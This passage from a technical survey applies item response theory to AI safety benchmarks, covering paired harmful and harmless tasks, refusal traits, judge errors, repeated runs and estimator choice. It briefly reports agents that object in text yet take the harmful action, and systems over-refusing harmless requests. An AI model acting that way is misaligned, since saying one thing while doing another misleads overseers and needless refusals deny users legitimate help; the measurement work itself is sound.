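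One remedy is to pair each harmful request with a harmless task that needs the same skills. Bonás, Laitz and colleagues (2026) did this in *Lumen-bench* for systems that operate simulated workplace software. One harmful request is to set a hiring filter that shows only male candidates. For each of 11 such requests, they wrote a legitimate task that uses the same operations. They tested 30 systems on both versions, in five languages and under two sets of instructions.

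The systems completed 82.8% of the 3,300 legitimate tasks. In the remaining cases, about one in six, a system could have avoided the harmful action only because it was unable to carry it out. Excluding those cases raised the rate of harmful actions only slightly, from 9.48% to 9.92%, which implies a rate of about 7% among the excluded pairs. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed all 110 of its harmless tasks and took no harmful action on the paired requests, which is good evidence that it behaved safely on them. But 11 pairs are a small sample of the benchmark's 108 scenarios, and the correction could be large for a particular weak system even though it was small on average.

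Lumen-bench also shows why a written refusal may not deserve a score of 1 when the system can act. In 8.57% of the 16,822 cases in which a system responded to a harmful request by making substantive use of the software, it refused or objected in its text but took the harmful action anyway, according to the AI judge used by Bonás and colleagues. A script that read only the text could record those cases as refusals. The share is uncertain because a human labeller agreed with only two thirds of the judge's labels of this kind in a small Portuguese sample.

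A system that misunderstands a harmful request can appear to refuse it. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 61 configurations of systems from five developers on harmful prompts in ten languages. The Grok systems seemed safer in languages with little training data, such as Bengali, than in English, so they checked whether those systems had failed to understand the prompts. They found incomprehension in 2.2% of cases, and correcting for it changed the rate of unsafe responses by less than 1%. Smaller systems may well misunderstand more often.

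The opposite error also occurs. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small language models on several tasks, two of which require a one-letter or one-word answer. Some of the models then answered harmful questions with a single character. Llama Guard, a classifier that labels content safe or unsafe, marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. Recording them as unusable outputs would have avoided the error.

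### Eight benchmarks and three traits

Even with perfect judges, safety benchmarks may measure different traits. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this with 192 systems and eight benchmarks containing 5,255 items. They collected one response per item and scored it with the judge each benchmark prescribes. A score of 1 always meant the outcome the benchmark rewards: a refusal on most of the harmful-request benchmarks, an answer on OR-Bench-Hard (a set of harmless requests that look harmful), and a truthful answer on TruthfulQA.

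They first fitted a separate 2PL to each benchmark, which gave every system up to eight abilities. They then applied factor analysis, which looks for a small number of underlying traits that could explain the correlations between measurements, to the 134 systems with valid scores on every item. One trait explained 47% of the variance in the abilities, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They grouped the benchmarks as follows:

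| Trait | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB, with OR-Bench-Hard in the opposite direction |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench and Health-ORSC |

HarmBench and SORRY-Bench are nearly interchangeable, with a correlation of 0.89 between the abilities they measure. Both correlate negatively with OR-Bench-Hard, between −0.67 and −0.77. Systems that refuse more harmful requests therefore tend to refuse more harmless ones too, as the tree model would predict if a single refusal trait caused both. These negative correlations explain only 45% to 59% of the variance, so some systems distinguish harmful from harmless requests better than others that are equally strict.

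Refusal strictness is almost uncorrelated with truthfulness (0.01) and moderately correlated with contextual harm (0.65). A benchmark's stated purpose does not reliably indicate which trait it measures. For example, Do-Not-Answer and AdvBench both consist of requests that a system should decline, but neither is grouped with HarmBench.

The third trait is the least certain. Some statistical criteria favoured two traits, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues treat only "at least two" as a firm conclusion. They also say that the traits' names summarise the groupings and are not validated concepts. The contextual-harm group may have a simpler explanation. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only two of the eight benchmarks scored by string matching, which looks for particular wording in the response, and this could partly explain the correlation between them.

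### What averaging does to the score

The negative correlations can make an average of the benchmarks misleading. A system that refuses every request scores 100% on HarmBench, 100% on SORRY-Bench and 0% on OR-Bench-Hard, an average of 67%. A system that refuses 70% of the requests on each harmful set and answers 60% of the harmless ones has the same average, although it is far more useful.

A composite of this kind is also hard to estimate from a short test. The mean of the three pairwise correlations among HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard is −0.18. Stricter systems tend to score higher on the first two and lower on OR-Bench-Hard, so much of what the first two share cancels out in the composite. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues ranked systems using 25 informative items chosen for each one, the rank correlation with the full composite was 0.79. After they reversed the OR-Bench-Hard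 scores so that all three benchmarks rose with strictness, the mean correlation became +0.78 and the rank correlation 0.96.

The same reversal helped with all eight benchmarks. With 25 random items, it raised the rank correlation from 0.65 to 0.82. Without the reversal, no method of choosing better items produced as large a gain.

Reversing the scores makes the composite coherent, but it is still not a safety score, because a system that refused everything would now score 100% on all three refusal benchmarks. An evaluator who wants to know whether a system is both safe and useful should report its refusal rates on harmful and harmless requests separately. Anyone who combines the two rates has to decide how many unnecessary refusals are as bad as one harmful answer, and no statistical model can settle that.

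### The HarmBench audit

A single benchmark can also mix several traits. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) looked for one refusal trait in data from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard from Stanford. Four of its datasets might measure such a trait, but on three of them nearly every system passed nearly every item, with mean pass rates between 92% and 94%. Only the fourth, HarmBench, with a pass rate of 67%, separated the systems.

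The resulting matrix has 81 systems and 398 items. Two AI judges had rated each response on a five-point scale, and Stewart and colleagues counted it as a pass only if both gave the top rating. The items are of three types:

- 199 standard items, which make a harmful request directly.
- 99 contextual items, which place the request in a longer scenario.
- 100 copyright items, which ask the system to reproduce protected text.

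The researchers hid a random fifth of the cells, fitted several item response models to the rest, and measured how well each one predicted the hidden results. They repeated this with five random splits. Their main measure was log-loss:

log-loss = −(1/N) Σ [y·ln P + (1 − y)·ln(1 − P)]

Here N is the number of hidden cells, y is the actual result and P is the predicted chance of a pass. Lower values are better. Predicting the average pass rate of 67% for every cell would give about 0.63.

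| Item response model | One trait | Three traits, one per item type |
|---|---|---|
| 1PL | 0.330 | 0.263 |
| 2PL | 0.470 | 0.258 |
| 3PL (adds floors) | 0.322 | 0.261 |

The best model with one trait had a log-loss of 0.322. The 2PL with three traits reached 0.258 and did better in all five splits. A version with seven traits, one for each of HarmBench's harm topics, was only slightly better, at 0.255, and needed many more parameters.

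The one-trait 2PL's log-loss of 0.470 is a poor baseline because the fitting procedure evidently missed a better solution. The 2PL includes the 1PL as a special case, so a successful fit should match the visible cells at least as well. But the fit statistics that Stewart and colleagues report imply a log-loss on those cells of about 0.47 for the 2PL and 0.31 for the 1PL, so overfitting doesn't explain the 2PL's poor prediction. Comparing 0.470 with 0.258 would greatly exaggerate the benefit of extra traits. The 1PL is a fairer baseline, and compared with it, the three traits still lower the log-loss from 0.330 to 0.263.

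### How a floor can hide a missing trait

Comparing the one-trait 3PL with the failed 2PL also makes the benefit of floors look larger than it is. The 3PL's advantage is 0.148 over the 2PL but only 0.008 over the 1PL. With three traits in the model, adding floors did not improve prediction (0.261 with floors against 0.258 without). If the floors had described lenient judging or some other lasting property of the items, they should have helped there too. In the one-trait model, they probably compensated in part for the missing traits.

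The copyright items show how this could happen. Stewart and colleagues argue that whether a system reproduces a protected text depends mostly on whether it memorised the text in training. Suppose that 40% of the permissive systems never memorised a certain song. They cannot reproduce the lyrics, so they score 1 without refusing anything. The other 60% reproduce them and score 0. A model with one trait sees permissive systems passing 40% of the time and can fit this with a floor:

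P(score of 1) = 0.4 + 0.6σ

This floor is correct for the group but not for any single system in it, like the shared ceiling of 0.6 in the earlier example. A model with a separate copyright trait does better because it uses each system's results on the other copyright items to predict whether that system will reproduce the text requested in this one.

The estimated correlations fit this account. The standard and contextual traits correlate at 0.785, but the copyright trait correlates at only 0.451 with the standard trait and 0.603 with the contextual one. Stewart and colleagues did not measure memorisation directly. An evaluator could measure it by also asking each system for equally famous texts that are out of copyright, much as Bonás and colleagues paired harmful requests with harmless tasks.

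If a floor improves the fit on a safety benchmark, the evaluator should therefore try adding a trait before attributing the floor to a lenient judge. This applies to the floor that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found on HarmBench, because they fitted only one trait to each benchmark when they compared the 2PL with the 3PL. Reading a sample of permissive systems' passing responses would help to decide between the explanations. The sample would include harmful answers if the judge was lenient, but not if the systems passed because they lacked memorised text.

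### One refusal trait or several

The copyright items do not account for all of the difference. Stewart and colleagues removed them and refitted the 2PL, first with a single trait and then with separate traits for standard and contextual items. The log-loss was 0.293 with one trait and 0.278 with two, and the two-trait model did better in all five splits. The gain is small, and they do not claim it proves that there are two distinct kinds of refusal.

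Using one trait for all items can also create false differences between developers. Two systems with the same θ should be equally likely to pass an item, whoever built them. When Stewart and colleagues matched 21 OpenAI systems and 11 Anthropic systems on a single θ, their main test found 13 items on which the two groups still differed. When they matched the systems on a separate ability for each item type, only one such item remained. Part of this drop may be an artefact, because each separate ability is estimated from fewer items and can absorb real differences between the developers.

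By contrast, Zhang, Patel and colleagues concluded that systems refuse different kinds of harm mainly through one shared mechanism. In their data from MultiJail, a benchmark of harmful prompts in ten languages, the strongest factor accounted for 7.4 times as much variation as the next. On a second benchmark, XSafety, the ratio was 3.3, just above their cutoff of 3, and they call that result borderline. Many of their 61 configurations were the same system at different temperatures, so they had fewer than 61 independent test-takers.

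The two findings can be reconciled, because a second trait can improve predictions even when the first is dominant. The researchers also divided the items differently. Zhang, Patel and colleagues compared harm topics, and in the seven-trait model of HarmBench, the correlations between topics other than copyright were also mostly between 0.65 and 0.85. The clearest separation on HarmBench was between declining a dangerous request and not reproducing a text. One strictness score across harm topics is therefore a reasonable approximation, but copyright items need their own score, and an evaluator with enough contextual items should check whether those do too.

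## Using repeated runs to measure inconsistent answers

Suppose two invented systems both average 60% on a benchmark of 100 items. Steady always solves the same 60 items and always fails the other 40. Erratic solves every item 60% of the time. More runs won't help Steady with an item it fails, whereas each of Erratic's failures is a slip on an item it usually solves. With one run per item, both systems produce a row of about 60 ones and 40 zeros.

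The difficulty of the failed items is only weak evidence of whether a system answers inconsistently. Steady may fail mostly hard items, while Erratic fails a mix of easy and hard ones. But a system that consistently failed an odd mix of items would have the same row of results as Erratic.

Repeated runs separate the two systems:

| Chance on a randomly chosen item | Steady | Erratic |
|---|---|---|
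| One success in one run | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Two successes in a row | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Three successes in a row | 0.60 | 0.216 |

On 100 items, Steady would pass 60 in both runs and Erratic would pass about 36 in both, with a standard deviation of 5, so two runs are enough to tell them apart here.

Let p be a system's chance of success on an item. With one run per item, we can estimate only the average of p across items, and many different sets of values average 0.6. With two independent runs per item, the share of items passed both times estimates the average of p². Subtracting the square of the average of p then gives the variance of p across items. The variance is 0.60 − 0.36 = 0.24 for Steady and 0.36 − 0.36 = 0 for Erratic.

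A few runs per item measure a system's overall inconsistency better than they show which particular failures were slips. For example, a system that solves an item 90% of the time has a 33% chance of passing exactly four runs out of five, but a system that solves it half the time still has a 16% chance of doing so.

Refusals still go in their own matrix. If a system refuses an item twice and solves it three times, its ability record for that item is three passes in three attempts.

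### Fitting counts instead of single answers

With n runs of an item, the evaluator records the number of passes, k, instead of a single 0 or 1. The binomial distribution gives the probability of that count:

P(k passes) = n! / (k!(n − k)!) · P^k · (1 − P)^(n − k)

Here P is the chance of success under an item response model such as the 2PL. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) uses this formula to simulate five runs per item, with P from the 2PL.

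The plain binomial assumes that a system's runs on an item are independent once its ability and the item's parameters are known. But a system may have memorised one item or misread another every time. If the item response model gives a system a 60% chance of answering correctly, the binomial predicts five identical results only 9% of the time, although a system like Steady would always produce them.

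Real systems are often closer to Steady. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, has published repeated runs of many agents on the same tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), as reported in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026), found that 83% of the sets of runs were unanimous, compared with about 60% predicted if runs were independent.

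The remedy is a spread term, u, for each pair of system and item:

P = σ(a(θ − b) + u), where u has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation τ

A positive u means the system does better in every run on this item than its ability predicts. The remaining variation between runs is inconsistency. Unlike an item ceiling, which applies one slip rate to all systems, u can differ between systems.

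Estimating τ requires repeated runs. With one run per item, averaging over u only flattens the item's curve, as a lower discrimination would. For example, an item with a = 1.5 and τ = 2 has almost the same single-run curve as one with a = 0.97 and τ = 0.

The beta-binomial distribution is a simpler alternative. It assumes a correlation ρ between runs of the same item, so n runs provide as much information about the average success rate as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent runs. If ρ is 0.5, five runs provide as much information as about 1.7 independent runs. Nguyen and Fithian use this distribution in one of their models so that tasks with many runs do not dominate the fit.

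Some item response models use the success rate k/n instead of the count k. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) assumes that success rates follow a beta distribution around the predicted value, and reports that this model needs far fewer systems than one fitted to right/wrong answers. However, Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues point out in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) that beta models cannot accept values of exactly 0 or 1 without an adjustment. The success rate is 0 or 1 whenever all runs of an item fail or all succeed, so counts are the safer choice when there are only a few runs per item.

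### Intervals that keep an item's runs together

Suppose that the evaluator runs each of the 100 items five times and treats the 500 results as independent. The standard error of the score is then 2.2 percentage points for both systems, which is wrong for Steady:

| Standard error of the score | Steady | Erratic |
|---|---|---|
| For new items of the same kind | 4.9 points | 2.2 points |
| For these 100 items only | 0 | 2.2 points |

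Repeating the runs adds no information about how Steady would score on new items, so the error in that estimate is the same as with one run. Its score on the 100 items themselves is exact.

The general formula, for N items with R runs each, is

variance of the score = (B + W/R)/N

B is the variance of p between items, and W is the average across items of p(1 − p), the variance between runs of the same item. To estimate W, the evaluator calculates R/(R − 1) · p̂(1 − p̂) for each item, where p̂ is the item's observed pass rate, and averages the results. The estimate of B is the variance of the observed pass rates minus W/R. If only the present items matter, the variance of the mean score is W/(NR).

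*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured both parts for 16 systems on 99 programming problems, with five runs for each problem and prompt. Intervals that treated all runs as independent were typically half the correct width for new problems and twice the correct width for the same problems. With correct intervals for new problems, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs on the leaderboard were too close to separate.

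A clustered bootstrap produces intervals for new items without these formulas. The evaluator draws items at random with replacement, keeps all the runs of each drawn item together, and recalculates the score. After a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores form the interval. The same procedure works for an ability estimate if the item parameters stay fixed. The evaluator should also draw items together if they share a passage or belong to the same task family, as Zhao does with METR's tasks.

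### What single-run time horizons leave open

METR's time horizons show how single runs can mislead. METR plots an agent's success rate against the time a human needs for each task and fits a curve. The time horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 50%. Some analysts concluded from the shape of such curves that an agent's risk of failure per minute falls as it works through a task.

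Zhao proved that single-run curves cannot establish this. Suppose each task has a constant risk of failure per minute, high for some tasks and low for others. Most of the long tasks the agent completes will be low-risk, so the averaged curve flattens as if the risk were falling.

In Zhao's statistical model, the chance of completing a task of length t is

exp(−Z(t/s)^k)

where Z is the task's own level of risk and s sets the time scale. The risk rises during a task if k is above 1 and falls if k is below 1. If the averaged curve has the form 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where h is the time horizon, every k from β upwards can produce it.

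The chance of two successes on the same task is exp(−2Z(t/s)^k), which is also the chance of one success on a task 2^(1/k) times as long. The gap between the curves for one success and two therefore reveals k. For a curve with β = 0.8, the results at the 50% time horizon are:

| Risk of failure during a task | k | One success | Two successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | 0.8 | 50% | 33% |
| Stays constant | 1 | 50% | 36% |
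| Rises | 2 | 50% | 43% |

Zhao applied a version of this method to METR's data and found no clear evidence of falling risk for any system. The results suggested rising risk for the five strongest systems in the earlier of two data releases and for most of the strongest systems in the later one. In the later release, this pattern disappeared when Zhao analysed tasks with measured human times separately from tasks with estimated times.

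These conclusions assume that runs are independent given the task and that the spread of risk levels is the same for short and long tasks. They also assume that a long task is like a short one continued for longer, which cannot be tested with METR's data because no task appears at several lengths.

Any analysis of repeated runs needs the runs to be independent. Runs launched together may share a server fault or a cached response, which makes the system look more consistent than it is. Zhao therefore added a comparison that used only runs from different batches. Evaluators can guard against this problem by launching repeats separately.

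### A ceiling from repeated attempts

Repeated attempts can also suggest how many tasks a system will never complete. Erratic's chance of at least one success rises from 60% with one attempt to 84% with two and 94% with three, while Steady's stays at 60%. If the chance levels off below 100% as attempts increase, this suggests that some tasks are out of reach, whether because of inability, refusal or a missing tool.

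Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UpBench*, fitted such a limit to AI agents doing 322 real freelance jobs. They multiplied the usual formula for success within k attempts by a ceiling, and listed safety and policy restrictions among the reasons for it. Their Claude Sonnet 4 agent completed 39.8% of jobs at the first attempt and 51.2% after a second. They fitted a ceiling of 0.57 to these results and the agent's result after a third attempt. They used the same ceiling to predict third-attempt results for agents based on Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.

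The estimate is very uncertain because Yi and colleagues fitted three parameters to three data points. They warn that quite different values could fit almost equally well, and they doubt that different agents share a ceiling. The attempts were also not independent, because human reviewers gave the agent feedback before each retry.

Some failed jobs also never got a second attempt (about 18% of the Claude agent's failures, judging by the published rates), which could make the ceiling too low. The 0.57 figure describes one agent on a whole set of jobs, so it doesn't give the ceiling of an individual item or identify which jobs the agent can't do.

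### Variation between rewordings

A system that gives the same answer every time to one wording of a question may give a different answer to another wording. Suppose an evaluator writes five versions of an item and runs each several times. A system could pass 60% of the runs either by always passing three versions and always failing the other two, or by passing each version 60% of the time.

The word "slip" therefore needs a qualifier. A slip rate between runs is the chance that the system fails a prompt it usually passes, and asking again would often help. A slip rate between rewordings is the share of wordings on which the system fails a question it can usually answer. Rephrasing the prompt might help with these failures, but repeating it may not.

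*What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?* (Jo and Wilson, 2025) shows why one wording per item is not enough. It treats the success rate on a particular wording as the rate for the underlying question plus an effect of the wording. Adding 0.1 to the question's rate and subtracting 0.1 from the wording's effect changes no prediction, so the data cannot separate the two, even with more runs of the same wording.

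Jo and Wilson then compared original benchmark wordings with sets of rewordings. Across seven small systems and eight tasks, scores differed systematically in 38 of the 56 combinations, by up to 15 percentage points in either direction. For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, tested on two benchmarks, the difference was at most 8 points. They call these differences bias, but that term is justified only if the rewordings are a fair sample of how people would ask the question.

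They also measure each item's sensitivity to wording as the average distance between the score on each wording and the item's mean score. For right/wrong scores, this equals 2q(1 − q), where q is the share of wordings passed. But Erratic's expected sensitivity would be close to 0.48 even if wording had no effect on it, because its answers vary from run to run. An evaluator needs at least two runs of each wording to separate this variation from the effect of wording.

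Jo and Wilson compute confidence intervals with the clustered bootstrap, which draws items at random and keeps all the rewordings of each. They also propose an adaptive test, based on the 2PL, that reached comparable standard errors with 4% to 27% of the items. But the test's formula for standard errors counts every rewording as separate evidence about ability. If a system has lasting strengths and weaknesses on particular items, as METR's unanimous runs suggest, those standard errors are too small.

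### When the scoring varies

Some apparent inconsistency comes from the scoring. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues repeatedly collected responses from systems hosted by outside providers. The median share of items on which a system's results differed between collections was 2.8% on Do-Not-Answer, which is scored by a classifier, and 25% on TruthfulQA, where the judge measures similarity to reference answers and applies a cutoff.

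The two benchmarks contain different items, so the judge may not explain the whole gap. But when a similarity score is near the cutoff, a trivial change of wording can turn a pass into a failure, and an evaluator who saw only the labels would count this as a slip. Random labelling errors alone could produce such a figure. If a judge mislabelled 15% of responses at random, a perfectly consistent system would seem inconsistent on about 25% of items.

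Scoring a saved response twice shows whether a judge gives different labels to the same text. A similarity judge returns the same score each time, so rescoring can't reveal its errors. The evaluator should therefore also read pairs of responses whose labels differ and check whether the answer itself changed.

The hosted system can change too. One system in the study disagreed with its own responses from two months earlier on 33.6% of TruthfulQA items, whereas ordinary variation would have produced about 2%. The evaluator should run repeats close enough together to avoid such changes, and record the date and provider of each run.

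### Dividing a fixed budget

For estimating an average score, new items are usually worth more than new runs. Suppose that B is 0.18 and W is 0.06, so three quarters of the variance in a single result comes from differences between items, about the same as the median in Zhou and colleagues' data. An evaluator with 500 runs could use them in several ways:

| Design | Standard error for new items |
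|---|---|
| 500 items, 1 run each | 2.2 points |
| 250 items, 2 runs each | 2.9 points |
| 100 items, 5 runs each | 4.4 points |

Even unlimited runs would have narrowed the intervals in Zhou and colleagues' study by only 14% for the median system and 23% for the most variable one. The study used a low temperature of 0.3 and a single programming benchmark. Repeating runs should help more at higher temperatures or on benchmarks with more items of medium difficulty.

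The calculation changes if items are expensive to write and check. If a new item costs C and a run costs c, the best number of runs per item is

R = √(W·C / (B·c))

With the values above, if an item costs $50 and a run costs $0.50, R is 5.8, or about six runs per item. If each run costs $10, as it might for an agent on a long task, R is 1.3.

Besides improving precision, repeated runs let an evaluator measure inconsistency, which is impossible with one run per item. Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot of two or three runs per item to estimate B and W, with the rest of the budget spent on items. Separating the variation between runs from the variation between wordings takes at least four runs of an item, two for each of two wordings. With 900 runs and 600 items, an evaluator could run every item once, then choose 100 at random and run each three more times, once with the original wording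 and twice with a new one.

The items to rerun have to be chosen at random. Rerunning only the failures, on the grounds that they might be slips, inflates the score. If an evaluator ran each of Erratic's failed items four more times and averaged all the runs of each item, its expected score would rise from 60% to 79%, because the items it passed by luck would not be rerun. Extra runs of a suspicious failure are still useful for diagnosing that item, as long as the evaluator keeps them out of the average.

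## Fitting the model with few systems and testing the extra parameters

Tests of people often have thousands of examinees, while AI benchmarks have tens or hundreds of systems and usually far more items. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) fitted a 2PL to results from 24 systems, which left 24 ones and zeros for estimating each item's difficulty and discrimination. A 4PL would have to estimate four parameters per item from the same 24 responses.

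The ceiling is the hardest of the four to estimate, because only systems far above an item's difficulty provide much information about it. Suppose a panel has 170 systems with normally distributed abilities (mean 0, standard deviation 1) and every item has a = 1.5. A system must be about two units above an item's difficulty before σ(a(θ − b)) reaches 0.95. For a true ceiling of 0.9, treating those systems as if they had reached it gives roughly:

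| Item difficulty | Systems strong enough | Standard error of the ceiling | Chance that all of them pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 88 | 0.03 | Under 0.1% |
| −1 | 29 | 0.06 | 5% |
| 0 | 4 | 0.15 | 66% |
| 1 | Probably none | No estimate | No estimate |

If all the strong systems pass, the item appears to have no ceiling. On an item of average difficulty, this would happen about two times in three. Ceilings are hard to estimate even on large human tests. In simulations with 5,000 examinees and weak prior assumptions, *The No-U-Turn sampler and its mixture-modeling revision* found that the choice of algorithm affected how well the fit recovered the ceilings.

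### Four kinds of estimator

Marginal maximum likelihood starts by assuming a distribution for the abilities, usually the standard normal, and averages over it:

L(items) = ∏ᵢ ∫ P(row i | θ, items) · φ(θ) dθ

Here φ is the normal density and the product runs over the systems. This likelihood doesn't depend on individual abilities, so the evaluator only has to estimate the item parameters. The usual algorithm computes how probable each ability level is for each system, given the current item parameters, and then updates the item parameters using those probabilities. It repeats these steps until the likelihood stops rising. The evaluator then fixes the item parameters and estimates each system's ability.

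Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) draws thousands of plausible sets of parameters instead of finding a single best one. It starts from arbitrary values, repeatedly proposes a change, and accepts or rejects it by a rule that favours values consistent with the data and the priors. The spread of the draws gives the error bars. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) uses MCMC to fit a 2PL to language models.

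MCMC can be slow, and the evaluator has to check that it worked. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026), which fits a 1PL, uses three diagnostics:

- R-hat compares chains of draws and should be close to 1 if they agree.
- The effective sample size is the number of independent draws that would be as informative as the actual, correlated ones.
- Divergent transitions are steps at which the sampler's numerical approximation broke down.

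Good values on all three mean that the sampler probably explored the distribution properly, but the data may still contain little information about a ceiling.

Variational inference replaces the exact distribution of the parameters with the closest match from a simpler family, such as a separate normal curve for each parameter. *Variational Item Response Theory* (2020) reports that its version was much faster than earlier Bayesian methods without losing accuracy. The simplification can make error bars too narrow, so one precaution is to fit a smaller data set with a slower method too. *Learning Latent Parameters without Human Response Patterns* (2019) did this with a Rasch model on human data, because the slower method, marginal maximum likelihood, would not scale to its larger data sets.

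Neural estimators train networks to output the abilities and item parameters, which then go into an ordinary item response formula.

*Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared tools of all four kinds. It took item parameters and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks and simulated response matrices under three common item response models, for 18,000 conditions in total. The classical estimators could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The scalable estimators were faster, but they could give unreliable item parameters and rankings when there were few systems or when abilities were not normally distributed.

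Jiang and colleagues also discuss the sample sizes and diagnostics that make the results trustworthy. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) cites an older rule from human testing that a stable 2PL needs at least 200 test-takers. Many AI panels are smaller than that, even before the evaluator adds a floor or ceiling parameter.

### Priors and other remedies

Small panels can produce infinite estimates. If the 60 weakest systems fail an item and all the others pass it, a steeper curve always fits better, so the estimated discrimination grows without limit. If every system passes an item, its estimated difficulty falls without limit. Evaluators usually drop items that all systems pass or all fail, and limit the estimates for the remaining items with priors, which add a penalty to the likelihood for implausible values.

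The priors have to cover abilities and difficulties as well as discriminations. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* tried to fit a 2PL model to 15 systems with a penalty on the discriminations only. The discriminations stayed below 1.7, but the abilities ranged from −15.9 to 11.1 and the difficulties from −31.9 to 25.2, and the fit never converged. The curve depends on the product a(θ − b), which can still grow when only the discrimination a is limited. The study with 24 systems avoided this by putting normal priors on both the systems' and the items' parameters.

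Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured how much priors helped in their 2PL. They split the systems into two random halves, fitted each half separately, and selected the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first. They then checked how much of that discrimination remained in the second half, averaging over ten splits:

| Benchmark | Without priors | With priors |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 28% | 68% |
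| HarmBench | 38% | 76% |

Some loss is normal, because items reach the top of any ranking partly by luck. The same is true of the items with the lowest fitted ceilings, so an evaluator can repeat the split-half test with ceilings before treating a list of these items as evidence of refusals.

With few strong systems, a prior on the ceiling can largely determine the estimate. Suppose the prior is equivalent to 20 imaginary responses from strong systems, 18 of them passes. If two of four real strong systems pass the item, the estimated ceiling is 20/24 = 0.83, although the observed pass rate is 0.5. If 44 of 88 pass, the estimate is 62/108 = 0.57. An evaluator can check whether the prior is determining the estimates by refitting the model with a different prior and seeing whether the ceilings change.

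Another remedy is to estimate fewer parameters. The floor can stay fixed at the chance rate, and items on one topic can share a ceiling. If 50 pathogen questions of average difficulty share a ceiling, the four strong systems in the first table provide 200 responses for estimating it instead of four. But if one of the four refuses all 50 questions, the shared ceiling falls to about 0.75. That estimate is still based on only four systems and may be wrong for others.

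The evaluator can also estimate the abilities first and then fit each item separately, as in the forced-ceiling test described earlier. Each fit is then small and fast, but any error in the ability estimates carries over to the ceilings. The first step should therefore use items that few systems refuse.

### The comparison on eight safety benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also tested whether floors and ceilings improve the fit. They fitted the 1PL to the 4PL to each of their eight safety benchmarks by marginal maximum likelihood, with about 170 systems per benchmark. To compare the fits, they used two criteria that penalise extra parameters:

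AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

BIC = k · ln n − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of item parameters, L is the likelihood and n is the number of systems. Lower values are better. An extra parameter is worth adding only if it raises the log-likelihood, ln L, by more than 1 under AIC or by more than about 2.6 under BIC.

The table shows the change in AIC relative to the 2PL. The last column, calculated from the AIC values and the number of items, gives the change in log-likelihood from adding ceilings to the 3PL.

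| Benchmark | Items | AIC change, 3PL | AIC change, 4PL | Log-likelihood change from ceilings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 520 | +1,132 | +2,834 | −331 |
| HarmBench | 296 | −60 | +895 | −182 |
| SORRY-Bench | 438 | +450 | +1,090 | +118 |
| Do-Not-Answer | 802 | +1,066 | +3,284 | −307 |
| AHB | 676 | +603 | +2,049 | −47 |
| OR-Bench-Hard | 1,318 | +2,880 | +5,756 | −120 |
| Health-ORSC | 200 | +183 | +400 | +92 |
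| TruthfulQA | 817 | +1,554 | +2,997 | +96 |

Floors improved AIC only on HarmBench, where they raised the log-likelihood by about 1.1 per item, barely more than AIC requires, and BIC was worse by 863. A second trait that the model leaves out could also account for those floors, as the section on safety benchmarks explained. Ceilings did not improve either criterion on any benchmark.

The negative numbers in the last column mean that the 4PL fit had a lower likelihood than the 3PL fit on five benchmarks. This cannot happen when maximum likelihood fitting succeeds, because the 4PL includes the 3PL. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues conclude that the optimisation failed, as they would expect with up to about 5,000 parameters and only 170 rows of data. Their software's default priors on floors and ceilings may have contributed by pulling ceilings below 1 on items that do not need a lower ceiling.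 In either case, the results on these five benchmarks are not evidence that systems never slip.

On the other three benchmarks, ceilings raised the log-likelihood by 0.1 to 0.5 per item. An unnecessary parameter typically adds about that much by fitting noise, so these results are evidence against ceilings. The evidence is mild because most fits of models more complex than the 1PL reached the iteration limit before converging. The results for floors have a similar problem on AdvBench and OR-Bench-Hard, where the AIC values imply that the 3PL's likelihood was below the 2PL's.

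AIC and BIC can also rank models very differently when there are thousands of parameters. Even the 1PL had a better BIC than the 2PL on seven of the eight benchmarks, while the 2PL had the better AIC on all of them. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared models with one to four traits, AIC kept improving with each added trait, but BIC was best with two. They also checked how well each model predicted systems left out of the fit, which is a more direct test of an extra parameter than either criterion. The second trait raised the log-likelihood of those systems' responses by 14,718, the third by 6,794 and the fourth by only 2,286.

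### A neural four-parameter model

*Lost in Benchmarks* reports better results for the 4PL on capability benchmarks. Its method, PSN-IRT, uses one neural network to estimate a system's ability from its identifier and another to estimate an item's difficulty, discrimination, floor and ceiling from the item's identifier. The 4PL formula turns these estimates into a probability of success, and training adjusts both networks to reduce the log-loss. The networks do not use the questions' wording, so new items require retraining.

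The data cover 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, but only 12 systems. Eight were strong systems when selected, and the other four were weaker ones added to widen the range of ability. The table gives the accuracy and AUROC of predictions on held-out responses. Rank agreement compares the rankings from two halves of these responses, where 1 means identical rankings.

| Method | Item response model | Accuracy | AUROC | Rank agreement |
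|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 4PL | 72.1% | 0.701 | 0.970 |
| MCMC | 4PL | 70.7% | 0.728 | 0.970 |
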